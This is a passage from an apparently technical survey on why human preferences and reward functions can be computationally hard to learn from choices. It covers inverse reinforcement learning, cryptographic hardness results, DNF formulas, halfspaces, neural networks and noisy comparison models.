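A demonstration of a single step is enough to carry the result over to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Each morning a driver faces a random situation x, made up of n yes-or-no facts about weather, traffic and so on, and takes either road 0 or road 1. Let F_k now output a single bit. The driver's reward function is

r_k(x, a) = 1 if a = F_k(x), and 0 otherwise.

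The trip then ends, so the driver has no later consequences to plan for. The driver always takes the better road, and the observer knows everything about this setup except the key.

Each record therefore has the form (x, F_k(x)). The observer studies m of these records and outputs a reward function r̂. The observer can then predict the driver's choice in situation x by comparing r̂(x, 0) with r̂(x, 1) and picking the road with the higher reward. If these predictions match the driver in a fraction 1/2 + γ of new situations, the four-step test, with situations in place of pairs, separates F_k from R by at least γ − m/2ⁿ. So γ must again be negligible.

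We can also measure the failure by the driver's reward. A car that acts on r̂ gives the driver a reward of 1 when it takes the right road and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals its accuracy. The driver's own choices give a reward of 1 every morning. Choosing by coin toss would average 1/2, and no efficient form of IRL does noticeably better.

This difficulty does not come from the usual ambiguities in IRL, because the observer knows the planner and r_k determines which road is better in every situation. The observer can easily find rewards that fit the records, but those rewards don't help determine which road is better in tomorrow's situation.

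The problem has only one step because in a longer one, an observer could hide the difficulty inside the reward function. Suppose the driver could enter a string of 256 bits into the car's computer, one bit at a time, before choosing a road. The observer could then propose a reward function that gives 1 point for entering a key that reproduces every recorded choice and then taking the road that key selects. The observer could write this down without knowing the key, and checking whether a given string earns the point is quick. A perfect planner with this reward would almost always take the same road as the real driver, so the observer would technically have inferred a reward function that fits. But the observer couldn't use it to predict the driver's trips, because computing what the planner would do means finding the key, which is infeasible.

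With one step and two actions, anyone can optimize any efficiently computable reward by evaluating it twice, so the observer cannot avoid the search by outputting a reward that is hard to optimize. The restriction also makes the result stronger, because a general IRL method has to handle one-step problems too and so cannot be efficient either.

This is a direct corollary of the result for PRFs. The closest published result concerns agents that learn by trial and error instead of from demonstrations. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, study environments in which a few hidden states produce many different observations, as when a robot sees a different image every time it enters the same room. Earlier work had shown that finding a good way to act in such environments is at least as hard as the matching prediction problem, in which the learner receives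 labeled examples. Golowich and colleagues construct environments where exploring takes strictly more computation than predicting, under an assumption about noisy parity problems.

### Any kind of predictor, any choice of questions

The result also covers improper learning, in which the observer can use any form of predictor. An observer can predict the three-checklist tenant's choices by dropping the requirement to state three checklists, but a similar change does not help here because the four-step test uses only the predictor's outputs. The predictor can be a decision tree, a neural network with a trillion parameters or any other program, as long as it runs in polynomial time. Servedio adds that learning is hard even when every input is equally likely, so the difficulty does not come from a contrived selection of options.

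An observer who interviews the person instead of waiting for choices to happen, designing every comparison and adapting each one to the previous answers, still predicts no better than a coin flip. Learning theorists call a question about a case the learner chooses a *membership query*. In our test, we can pass each of the learning program's queries to the box, because the definition of a PRF allows it.

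For comparisons, the interview has to end before the interviewer sees the new pair. Otherwise they could ask how each new option compares with the same hundred others, and the one preferred more often would very probably have the higher utility. This works without any knowledge of the rule because the person's preferences form a ranking. For the driver, the right road in one situation reveals nothing usable about the right road in another, so the interviewer may keep asking questions after seeing the new situation, as long as they don't ask about that situation itself.

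### Learning as codebreaking

The rules so far are fairly general programs. The construction of Goldreich and colleagues shows that not everything with a small circuit is learnable, but a small circuit can compute almost anything that a fast program can. Kearns and Valiant asked whether much simpler rules are also hard to learn in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, presented in 1989 and published in full in 1994.

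They started from public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. In their analogy, the learner is an eavesdropper, Eve, who can encrypt messages of her choice to get as many pairs of coded and plain messages as she likes. If she could learn from these examples how to decrypt, the system would be insecure. A secure system therefore contains a function that nobody can learn efficiently from examples, although anyone who knows the secret can compute it quickly.

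In the RSA system, Alice picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product N together with an exponent e. To encrypt a number x, Bob computes the remainder of xᵉ after division by N. Alice recovers x by raising the encrypted number to a secret power d and again taking the remainder after division by N. For example, if N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 5 is encrypted as 26, the remainder of 5³ = 125 after division by 33, and 8 is encrypted as 17, the remainder of 8³ = 512.

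We can turn this into a preference. A collector decrypts the number of each auction lot with d and buys the lot if the result is odd. The collector buys lot 26, which decrypts to 5, and passes over lot 17, which decrypts to 8. The rule is short, since it consists of N, d and an instruction to decrypt.

If a learning program could predict the collector's purchases slightly better than chance, Eve could use it to break RSA. She has intercepted a coded message y and knows only N and e. She picks random numbers, encrypts each one, and labels the result "buy" if the original number was odd. These records look exactly like real purchases, so she can train the program on them without observing a collector. The program's prediction about lot y then gives her a better-than-even guess at whether Bob's message is odd. Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr proved in 1988 that even a slight advantage at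 guessing this one bit is enough to recover whole messages.

The proof depends on Eve's ability to make the records without the secret. An observer can study any number of the collector's purchases and still see only what they could have produced themselves.

This already gives a rule that is hard to learn, but decryption involves a long chain of multiplications, which a simple formula cannot carry out. Kearns and Valiant removed the chain by having each lot show the coded number y along with the remainders of y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on. The collector can then decrypt by multiplying the entries that correspond to 1s in the binary form of d and taking the remainder. In the example, d = 7 is 111 in binary, so the collector multiplies the first three entries, which for lot 26 are 26, 16 and 25. Their product is 10,400, which leaves 5 after division by 33. The extra entries don't help Eve break the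 code, because she can compute them from y herself.

Multiplying a list of numbers is easy enough that much simpler devices can do it. Kearns and Valiant used this to prove that three kinds of rules are hard to learn:

- *Boolean formulas*, which combine yes-or-no features with "and", "or" and "not";
- *finite automata*, which read a description one symbol at a time and remember only which of a limited number of states they are in;
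- *threshold circuits* with a fixed number of layers, in which each unit switches on if enough of its inputs are on, as in a simplified neural network.

In each case the size of the rule grows only polynomially with the length of the description. An efficient learner for any of the three would break RSA, factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4), and recognize quadratic residues (remainders of perfect squares). The learner would need an accuracy of only 1/2 + 1/p(n), for any fixed polynomial p in the number n of features, and its predictor could take any form.

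Finite automata can be hard to learn, even though they describe some ordinary ways of deciding. A tenant who reads an advertisement from top to bottom, with limited memory of what came before, decides like a finite automaton.

The theorem for these simpler rules is more limited. It assumes that particular problems in number theory are hard, and a fast factoring algorithm would solve them all, whereas the construction of Goldreich and colleagues works with any one-way function. The options must also come from a special source, because randomly chosen ones would almost never contain a correct list of squares. And Kearns and Valiant's observer cannot ask questions. Later work has found even simpler rules that are still hard to learn.

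### When interviews help and when they do not

An encryption system may be secure against an eavesdropper and still be broken by someone who can have messages they choose decrypted. Kearns and Valiant's proof therefore leaves open whether a learner who can ask questions could learn their rules. Dana Angluin had already shown that finite automata become efficiently learnable when the learner can ask questions.

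Angluin and Kharitonov found in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (outlined in 1991, published in full in 1995) that automata are an exception. They used an encryption system by Naor and Yung that stays secure even if an attacker can have any coded messages decrypted, as long as this access ends before the attacker sees the target. If an interviewer could learn the decryption rule, the attacker could run the interviewer's program and forward its questions to the decryption service. Whenever the program needed a random example, the attacker would encrypt a random bit and give the program both the bit and its encryption. The attacker would then give the program the target message as the new case to predict. If the program were right three times out of four, the attacker would be too, and the system would not be secure.

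Together with Kearns and Valiant's simplifying trick, this implies that all four kinds of rules are hard to learn from examples alone if any one of the same three assumptions holds.

| Kind of rule | Can an efficient observer learn it by also asking questions? |
|---|---|
| One finite automaton | Yes |
| Several finite automata, where an option passes if at least one accepts it | No |
| Boolean formula | No |
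| Threshold circuit with a fixed, large enough number of layers | No |

The first two rows describe similar tenants. An interviewer can work out the preferences of a tenant who reads advertisements in one way, with a limited memory. If the tenant has several such ways of reading and takes a flat that passes any of them, the same interviewer may be unable to work out the tenant's preferences.

Angluin and Kharitonov also used digital signatures to make questions useless. Only the holder of a secret can produce a valid signature for a given document, but anyone can check it. A wine collector might similarly refuse every bottle without the estate's genuine seal and judge the sealed ones by a private rule. An observer at auctions sees sealed bottles and learns from them. An interviewer can ask about bottles that no estate ever made, but unless they can forge a seal, the answer will always be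 "no", which they already knew.

Adding a seal in this way turns many rules, including those made of any number of checklists joined by "or", into rules for which interviews are no better than watching. Suppose one-way functions exist that even specially built circuits of polynomial size cannot invert. Then either an observer can learn these checklist rules efficiently without questions, at least when neither the rule nor the source of options is too complex, or no interviewer can learn them efficiently in general. Angluin and Kharitonov point out that their proof needs sources of options from which the observer cannot draw new cases unaided, because only the estate can seal a bottle. They left open whether questions might help with sources that the observer can imitate.

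### How far the theorem reaches

No efficient learner can handle every short program, because it would also have to handle the pseudorandom ones. This result does not establish how common the hard programs are. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that learning algorithms also limit what can be pseudorandom. For example, an efficient algorithm can learn halfspaces, the rules that give each feature a weight and compare the total with a threshold, so no halfspace can hide a key in this way. The theorem therefore does not apply to a person who chooses flats by weighing size against rent, even if they weigh many other features too.

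Golowich and colleagues raise a related worry about using the hardness of prediction to prove that other kinds of learning are hard. Prediction from labeled examples is often easy in practice, even for classes of rules that are hard in theory, such as neural networks. They attribute this to properties of natural data that nobody has managed to state precisely. The proof using the driver's hidden key is of the kind they worry about, because all of its difficulty lies in prediction. It shows that no method of IRL can work for every short reward function, but a method could still work for the reward functions people have.

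The key must also stay secret. For any particular person with key k, a short, fast program containing k predicts every choice perfectly. No single fixed preference is therefore unlearnable, and the theorem concerns methods that must work whatever the key is. An observer who can read the key from wherever the person stores it can predict the choices without learning from behavior. The proof applies only to observers who can see choices, including ones they request, but cannot see the mechanism that produces them.

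Finally, the theorem shows that every efficient learner fails once the key is long enough, but not how long that is. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a function as secure, by the usual standard, if nobody can break it at any input length, except perhaps at finitely many lengths. Those exceptions could include every length that matters for a human being.

The proof also guarantees less security for the function than it assumes for the generator. Suppose no test of fewer than 2⁸⁰ steps can distinguish the generator's output from random bits. For options with 128 features, the guarantee in Bogdanov and Rosen then covers only tests of up to roughly √(2⁸⁰/128) steps, or about 10¹¹, which a laptop can run within a minute.

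The theorem doesn't guarantee that keys of any particular length are hard to find, so the evidence for a given length comes from attempts to break real ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard, which dates from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key. The machine imagined earlier, which tests a billion billion keys a second, would try all of them in under a tenth of a second. Cleverer attacks on this cipher need less computation but far more data. Mitsuru Matsui's attack needs 2⁴³ examples, which a person making one choice every second would take about 280,000 years to supply. The cipher's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, has keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and Bogdanov and Rosen report no significant weakness in it despite close scrutiny. If someone's preferences followed that cipher with a 256-bit key, the reason to expect an observer to fail would be the record of failed attacks on it.

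## How simple can a preference rule be and still be hard to learn?

Some rules for choosing a flat are hard to learn even though they sound like ordinary taste and involve no cipher. We assume for now that people always follow their rules, so every record of their choices is correct.

### Weighted sums and priority lists

The preferences of a tenant who weighs size against rent are easy to learn. Suppose she takes 60 square meters at 900 euros over 50 square meters at 700. The extra ten square meters are worth more than 200 euros to her, so she values a square meter at more than 20 euros. If she also turns down 70 square meters at 1,300 euros in favor of the flat at 900, she values a square meter at less than 40 euros. Each comparison adds a linear inequality. With n features there are n unknown weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy every inequality in polynomial time.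 The earlier formula for the number of examples does not apply directly, because infinitely many sets of weights are possible, but Servedio gives a version that replaces ln |H| with a number close to n.

Other people don't trade features off. A parent buying a car may look first at whether it has side airbags, then at whether it has five doors, and so on, and let the first difference decide. Computer scientists treat this lexicographic rule as a type of *decision list*, a chain of "if this, then that, otherwise continue". Ronald Rivest's greedy algorithm learns such lists. The observer looks for a feature for which the parent always chose the car that had it, or always the car that lacked it, whenever the two cars differed on it. The observer puts that feature next on the list, drops the comparisons it settles, and repeats the search on the rest. The search always finds a feature, because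 the parent's highest remaining one qualifies. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 20! × 2²⁰ possible lists, and by the earlier formula about 1,220 comparisons are enough for an error of 5% and a failure probability of 1%.

A lexicographic rule is also a weighted sum with steep weights, such as 8, 4, 2 and 1, where each weight exceeds the total of those after it, so linear programming would predict the parent's choices too. The rules that an observer can learn easily are weighted sums, including lexicographic rules, and the single checklist, which the striking-out method learns.

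### Preferences that depend on other features

Someone may want white wine with fish and red wine with meat. A *conditional preference network* represents such tastes with a table for each feature. The table lists the preferred value of that feature for every combination of the other features that affect the preference. If two dinners differ only in the wine, the wine table shows which dinner the person prefers.

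To learn that table from such pairs, an observer has to find out which features matter. If k of the n features matter, the observer can try every set of k features and check whether some table fits the records, which takes about nᵏ steps. This is polynomial for any fixed k. With 100 features, there are 16 billion sets to try if seven matter, which is feasible, but about 5 × 10²⁰ if 20 matter. Servedio reports that no known method improves on this brute-force running time when the examples may come from any source.

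If k grows like the logarithm of n, the table has only polynomially many entries, so the rule is still short. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson designed encryption systems whose decryption rule depends on only about log n bits of the coded message. If those systems are secure, the argument Kearns and Valiant used for RSA shows that nobody can efficiently learn tables of this size. The same is true of flowcharts that people might use to decide, because a flowchart with polynomially many end points can represent any such table. A known algorithm learns a flowchart with s end points in about n^(log s) steps, which for flowcharts of this size is only slightly more than polynomial and far less than exponential.

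Comparing two dinners that differ in several features is a separate problem. A conditional preference network ranks one above the other only if a chain of single-feature improvements leads from the second to the first. Finding such a chain can be computationally hard even for someone who knows every preference table in the network.

### Values for whole bundles

A camper who already has a tent gains little from a second one, so a weighted sum of items overstates the value of a basket with both. Economists call such valuations *submodular*, meaning that an item adds less value the more the basket already holds. In *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016) asked how well an observer can predict which of two baskets a person prefers from comparisons alone.

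Their method works if some weighted sum w comes within a factor α of the person's true values v, so that v(S) ≤ w(S) ≤ α v(S) for every basket S. (A power of a weighted sum will also do.) The observer doesn't need to know w, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of baskets and use the person's comparisons to sort them from worst to best. These baskets serve as landmarks.
2. For every pair of landmarks, a lower one L and a higher one U, look for weights and a cutoff that put all sampled baskets worse than L below the cutoff and all those better than U above it. Linear programming finds them if they exist. Keep every success.
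3. To predict a new choice, look for a saved cutoff with one basket above it and the other below, and predict that the person prefers the one above.

The search in step 2 must succeed if U is worth at least α times as much as L. Any basket S worse than L then has w(S) ≤ α v(S) < α v(L) ≤ v(U), while any basket T better than U has w(T) > v(U), so a cutoff at v(U) separates them. The observer can't tell from comparisons which landmarks are that far apart, so it tries every pair.

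The resulting predictor is rarely wrong when one basket is worth more than α times the other, but it has no guarantee for closer pairs. If every item always adds at least 80% of its stand-alone value, then summing the stand-alone values overstates a basket's worth by at most a factor of 1.25, so α is 1.25. For all submodular valuations, meaning those with diminishing returns, Balcan and colleagues prove the guarantee with α equal to about √n, where n is the number of items. With 100 items, that covers only pairs where one basket is worth more than about ten times the other. They also show that no efficient learner can bring the factor much below n^(1/3), so the guarantee remains limited even for a rule as natural as diminishing returns.

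### Easy to predict, hard to write down

Suppose a tenant accepts a flat if it has

(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F),

where A is a balcony, B a lift, C a garden, D parking, E a ground-floor entrance and F permission to keep pets. Rules of this form, several checklists joined by "or", are *DNF formulas* (for "disjunctive normal form"). As the earlier coloring argument showed, recovering three checklists from examples is hard in general. But this tenant rejects a flat exactly when it lacks at least one feature from each pair. We can therefore write the same rule as eight conditions that must all hold:

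- A or C or E, A or C or F, A or D or E, A or D or F
- B or C or E, B or C or F, B or D or E, B or D or F

Six features and their opposites give 160 possible three-part conditions on distinct features, and the striking-out method narrows these down. If the accepted flats are varied enough, only the eight true conditions remain, and multiplying them out gives back the three pairs. In practice, some false conditions also remain because no accepted flat violated them, and the longer list may not factor into three checklists.

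Recovering a tenant's checklists can be much harder than predicting the tenant's choices. Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that recovering k checklists, where k is at least four, stays hard even if the observer may answer with up to 2k − 3 checklists. Servedio describes a later result for a tenant with just two checklists: an observer who must answer with at most 100 checklists cannot efficiently reach even 51% accuracy, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. An observer who uses the expansion into two-part conditions can predict the same tenant's choices as accurately as we like.

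The expansion grows rapidly with the number of checklists. With 162 features, three checklists needed about 34 million conditions, but ten would need about 10²⁵. Servedio notes that for a fixed number k of checklists, nobody in four decades has improved on the resulting running time of about nᵏ.

### A diner who wants one perfect course

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, proved that, assuming a certain kind of random puzzle is hard, no efficient learner can predict the choices at all when the number of checklists grows slightly faster than log n.

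Suppose a restaurant uses n ingredients, and a diner privately wants each one either included or left out. A menu has M courses. Each course makes K decisions, such as "with garlic, without chili, with lime", and leaves the other ingredients open. The diner orders a menu if at least one course gets all its decisions right. This rule consists of M checklists joined by "or", one for each course. Each checklist requires its course to avoid every wrong decision. If the diner wants garlic, for example, the first checklist includes the condition that course 1 does not specify "without garlic".

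The puzzle is to decide whether any taste would reject every course on a long list. A taste rejects a course if it disagrees with at least one of the K decisions. This is the K-SAT problem. For a long random list, the answer is almost certainly no. With K = 3, a given taste rejects a random course with probability 7/8. There are 2¹⁰⁰ tastes for 100 ingredients, so the chance that any of them rejects all 600 courses on a random list is at most 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 in 49,000. But it seems very hard to be certain about a particular list. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assume that for every exponent d, there is some K for which no efficient algorithm can recognize that no taste rejects every course on most random lists of nᵈ courses without also wrongly concluding this about some other lists.

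Now suppose an efficient program could learn to predict such diners. We could use it on the puzzle as follows:

1. Group the listed courses into menus of M courses, so that no ingredient comes up twice in the same menu.
2. Toss a coin for each menu. On heads, keep it and record that the diner refused it. On tails, swap it for a fresh random menu and record that the diner ordered that one.
3. Let the program draw its examples at random from these records.
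4. Test its predictor on all the records. If it is mostly right, answer that some taste may reject the whole list. If it is right only about half the time, answer that none does.

Suppose first that some taste rejects every course on the list. A diner with that taste would refuse every menu we kept, as recorded. The diner would also order nearly any fresh menu, because the probability that all M of its courses fail is only (1 − 2⁻ᴷ)ᴹ. Each additional course shrinks this probability by the same factor, so if M grows slightly faster than log n, all the fresh menus are very likely to have the right label too. The diner's rule then fits every record, so the program has to find an accurate predictor.

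If the list is random, the kept menus look just like the fresh ones, and the labels are coin tosses. We can make the list much longer than the number of examples the program needs, so that it trains on only a small share of the records. Its predictor is then right about half the time on the rest. We can therefore use the program's accuracy to tell whether the list is random, which contradicts the assumption. The exponent d must be free to grow because the list has to be longer than the number of examples an efficient program uses, which may be any fixed power of n.

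The barrier also applies to weak predictions. Learning theorists can convert any efficient method that always beats guessing by 1/nᶜ, for some fixed c, into an accurate one. So no efficient method can beat guessing by even that margin for every diner and every source of menus.

The diner's checklists consist only of mistakes to avoid, so removing a mistake from a menu never makes the diner like it less. Servedio explains that preferences with this property are essentially as hard to learn from examples alone as DNF formulas in general. This is because any rule can be given this property by adding, for each feature, a second feature that records its absence.

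Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, lowered the limit further by showing that learning is hard even if the number of checklists grows arbitrarily slowly. They assume that certain pseudorandom generators are secure even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* had already reached the same conclusion, but from an assumption that Allen and colleagues soon refuted.

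A form of the Daniely–Vardi result in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that for every exponent t, there is a fixed number of checklists that no polynomial-time learner can learn from nᵗ examples. An observer with unlimited computing power would need only about a constant times n examples. Each additional checklist may therefore be harmless in theory, since the running time stays polynomial, but the exponent on n has to keep rising as checklists are added.

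### Several weighted tests at once

Someone might accept a job only if the pay, hours and prospects are all good enough. Each is scored by a weighted sum of the job's features, and each score must reach its own cutoff. Geometrically, this rule is an *intersection of halfspaces*.

These rules are at least as hard to learn as the diner's. The diner refuses a menu if every course contains at least one wrong decision, and "at least one wrong decision" is a weighted test, or halfspace, in which every wrong decision counts 1 and the cutoff is 1. Predicting refusals therefore means learning an intersection of M halfspaces. Klivans and Sherstov had already used cryptography to prove a similar result in 2009. They showed that intersections of nᶜ halfspaces are hard to learn, for any fixed c above zero, if it is hard to find approximately the shortest vector in certain lattices, which are regular grids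 of points in many dimensions. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel and Vempala, 2026) describes a 2024 improvement by Stefan Tiegel, which shows under similar assumptions that learning an intersection of k halfspaces takes at least about n^(k/log k) steps, for k up to √n.

No polynomial-time method is known for learning a rule with two tests, but no proof rules one out. When a person turns down a job, the observer can't see which test it failed. Learning theorists call this the *credit assignment problem*. If the person said which test each rejected job failed, the observer could use linear programming to learn each test separately.

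Two results from 2026 narrowed the gap. In *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026) gave the first method for two tests that is substantially faster than 2ⁿ, taking roughly 2^√n time. The method guesses a random direction and looks only at options far out in that direction. If the direction lines up well enough with one test's weights, nearly all of those options get the same result on that test. If they fail, the person refuses nearly all of them, and if they pass, the other test alone decides, and linear programming can learn it. About one guess in 2^√n is good enough, so the method makes about 2^√n guesses.

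A month later, Patel and Vempala reached a similar running time for polynomially many tests, provided that few options fall very close to a cutoff. Their method takes a large sample of accepted options and a small sample of refused ones, and guesses that all the refused options failed the same test. Apart from logarithmic factors in the exponent, the running time matches the known cryptographic lower bounds, so a much faster method for many tests would break the lattice assumption. For n = 100 features, 2 to the power √n is about 1,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, but the logarithmic factors make the actual running time far higher than 1,000.

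### Small neural networks

A home buyer might turn the features of a house into impressions such as "quiet" or "run-down", combine these into broader judgments, and add up those judgments to score the house. A neural network with two hidden layers has this structure. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient learner can closely approximate the scores of all two-hidden-layer networks of polynomial size, assuming that a problem called Learning with Rounding is hard. In that problem, one must find a hidden vector from linear equations modulo a number, given only rounded answers. The result holds even when the features are independent and normally distributed and the learner sees the exact score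 of every example, which is more than comparisons reveal.

Daniely and Vardi had proved the same for three hidden layers, under their own assumption, by turning a hard rule on yes-or-no features into a network on continuous ones. The network treats a positive feature as a yes and a negative one as a no. With moderate weights it can't do this exactly, because its output changes gradually around zero. So another part of the network sets the score to zero whenever a feature is too close to zero to read reliably. Anyone with an example of the yes-or-no rule can turn it into an example for the network by drawing a random size for each feature, making it positive for a yes and negative for a no, and computing the score from the known label. An algorithm that learns these networks would therefore also learn the original rule. Chen and colleagues found a construction that needs one fewer layer.

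The exact boundary between easy and hard cases is unknown for networks with one hidden layer. The efficient methods that Chen and colleagues survey all need extra assumptions about the network's structure. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that, under an assumption related to lattices, these networks are hard to learn once the scores contain a little random noise.

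### The ladder of rules

In this table, "no" means that no efficient learner can predict every such person's choices (or scores, for neural networks) if the assumption in the last column holds.

| How the person decides | Can an efficient learner predict it? | Method or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One checklist | Yes | Striking out conditions |
| Priority list (lexicographic) | Yes | Rivest's greedy algorithm |
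| Weighted sum | Yes | Linear programming |
| Fixed number of checklists joined by "or" | Yes, but usually not in that form | Expansion into "or" conditions |
| One feature's preferred value depends on a fixed number of others | Yes, for options that differ only in that feature | Trying every set of features |
| Bundles with diminishing returns | Only for pairs far apart in value | Landmark pairs |
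| One feature's preferred value depends on about log n others, or a flowchart decides | No | Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson's encryption systems are secure |
| Two weighted tests, both required | Unknown | Best method takes roughly 2 to the power √n steps |
| Growing number of checklists joined by "or" | No | Local pseudorandom generators exist; for more than log n checklists, random K-SAT is hard |
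| Growing number of weighted tests, all required | No | The same assumptions, or hardness of lattice problems |
| Network with one hidden layer, bell-curve features | Unknown without noise | Known methods restrict the network |
| Network with two hidden layers, bell-curve features | No | Learning with Rounding is hard |

### The source of the options matters

Most of these hardness results concern learners that must work for every possible source of options, but the proofs use very particular sources. In the restaurant example, each course contains exactly K decisions, so the features "course 1 is with garlic", "course 1 is without garlic" and so on are nearly all "no". If we set each feature by an independent coin toss, a course would contain none of the n wrong decisions with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. The diner would refuse practically every menu, and an observer could predict that without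 learning anything about the diner's taste.

The same effect makes DNF formulas much easier to learn when the features are independent coin tosses. A checklist with 30 conditions then accepts about one option in a billion, so the observer can ignore it and look only for short checklists. Servedio gives a running time of about n^(log n) for this case, while the best known method for arbitrary sources takes roughly 2 to the power n^(1/3). If the observer can also ask about options they choose, Jeffrey Jackson's algorithm learns these formulas in polynomial time. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey of learning with and without quantum computers, reports that random examples are enough when the features are independent and the frequency of each has been shifted by a small random amount.

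Weighted tests are also easier to learn when the features follow a bell curve. In that case, according to Patel and Vempala, a polynomial-time method learns any fixed number of tests, and even a slowly growing number. When the features can follow any distribution, learning even two tests in polynomial time is an open problem.

Some preference rules are hard to learn even when the features come from a well-behaved source. The two-layer networks are hard with bell-curve features, and pseudorandom functions are hard with coin-toss features. Finding the k features that matter in a conditional preference is also difficult, since the fastest method Servedio reports for coin-toss features takes about n^(0.6k) steps. Real flats fit neither model exactly. Their features are not independent, because large flats tend to cost more and top floors tend to have lifts, but nobody chose the flats to hide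 a tenant's rule.

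## What do inconsistent choices do to the difficulty?

Suppose a tenant chooses the flat by the station over the flat by the park, then makes the opposite choice a week later. No set of weights can satisfy both of the resulting inequalities, so linear programming, which finds the weights of a perfectly consistent tenant, finds no solution. The observer has to look for weights that fit most of the records instead. The difficulty of this search depends on which comparisons people get wrong.

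### Comparisons as halfspaces

Suppose a person scores an option with features a = (a₁, …, a_d) by the weighted sum w·a = w₁a₁ + … + w_d a_d. They prefer option a to option b when w·a is larger than w·b, which is the same as

w·(a − b) > 0.

The choice therefore depends only on x = a − b, the difference between the two lists of features. If one flat is 10 square meters larger than another and costs 200 euros more, x is (10, 200). A tenant who values a square meter at 30 euros has weights (30, −1), so w·x is 100 and she takes the larger flat.

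The rule "choose the first option if w·x is positive" is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. The cutoff must be zero because swapping the two options turns x into −x and has to reverse the choice.

A decision to accept or reject a single flat has a cutoff, t. We can still write it as a comparison with staying in the current home by adding a feature, "is the current home", with weight t.

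### Patterns of error

| Pattern | Chance of a wrong answer on comparison x | Human errors that resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1/(1 + e^\|w·x\|) | Wavering between options of nearly equal value |
| Constant rate | The same η for every comparison | Slips, such as clicking on the wrong picture |
| Bounded, or Massart | Anything up to η, which is below one half, varying with x in an unknown way | Skimming long contracts, or guessing about unfamiliar products |
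| Arbitrary, or agnostic | Anything, even certainty | Anchoring, framing, habit, and whatever the weights leave out |

The last pattern includes more than mistakes. Someone whose choice of wine depends on the dish may never make a mistake, but if the observer's only features are "white wine" and "fish", no weighted sum of them captures that preference, and the observer has to count the choices that don't fit as errors.

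Errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model make inference little harder. The observer can use logistic regression, which picks the weights w that minimize the sum of ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over the records, where y is +1 if the person chose the first option and −1 otherwise. Each term is convex in w, so the minimum is easy to find. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) proves that a polynomial-time method recovers the choice probabilities for any distribution of options. The method needs about d/ε² records for a mean squared error of ε. Its running time grows only logarithmically with the size of the weights, so it stays fast for people who almost never err, whose large weights make their choice probabilities jump steeply from 0 to 1.

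Polynomial-time methods for errors at a constant rate have existed since the 1990s.

### Uneven errors

Suppose someone errs on 20% of comparisons that involve a long contract and never errs otherwise. If 2% of comparisons involve such a contract, the right weights mispredict only 0.4% of choices. But the known efficient methods for arbitrary features guarantee only that the error will be at most about 20%, the person's highest error rate on any kind of comparison.

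That guarantee is close to the best possible. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows that if *learning with errors* (LWE) is hard, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below some constant fraction of η, even when the best weights have almost no error. LWE is the problem of finding a hidden vector from linear equations modulo a number, where each equation is slightly off, and much of modern cryptography relies on it being hard.

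Bounded errors are harder to handle because methods designed for a constant error rate η rely on the errors being evenly spread. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* that this is odd, because someone with bounded errors errs no more often than someone who errs at rate η, so one might expect their records to be more informative.

The same paper studies a model closer to human error. The chance of a mistake can be anything up to a cap, which falls as the gap in value between the options grows, for instance along the Bradley–Terry curve. An efficient method achieves an error close to the average of the cap. It requires that no comparison be too close to a tie, but people are least consistent when options are nearly tied.

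Inferring the weights is much easier when the features follow a bell curve. A polynomial-time method then gets within ε of the best weights despite bounded errors, provided the boundary passes through the origin, as it does for comparisons. Accept-or-reject decisions have a cutoff, and the best method for them takes about d^(log 1/ε) steps. For this case, *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that takes a similar number of steps and either certifies that its predictor is nearly the best linear one or rejects the data as violating the assumptions. Such a certificate would help an observer of people, since nobody knows in advance how human errors are distributed.

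### When the errors can be anything

Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, studied the case where both the errors and the features can be arbitrary. The paper shows that if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient learner can predict choices noticeably better than a coin flip, even when some weighted sum of the features predicts nearly every choice.

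In Tiegel's construction, a few underlying quantities describe each option, and the listed features are all the products of these quantities up to some degree. The accepted options lie in thin parallel slabs perpendicular to a secret direction, and the rejected ones lie in slabs halfway between. A polynomial in an option's position along that direction separates nearly all the accepted options from the rejected ones, and any such polynomial is a weighted sum of the listed features. To an observer who doesn't know the direction, both groups appear to follow the same bell-shaped distribution.

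Each of these decisions is about a single option, so we can treat it as a comparison with staying put. The person can have a consistent ranking, with the accepted options above the current home and the rejected ones below it.

Very rare errors don't make the problem intractable. If the best weights mispredict at most about a (log d)/d fraction of records, the observer can keep drawing small batches until one has no errors, then fit weights to that batch by linear programming.

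### Stripes under a bell curve

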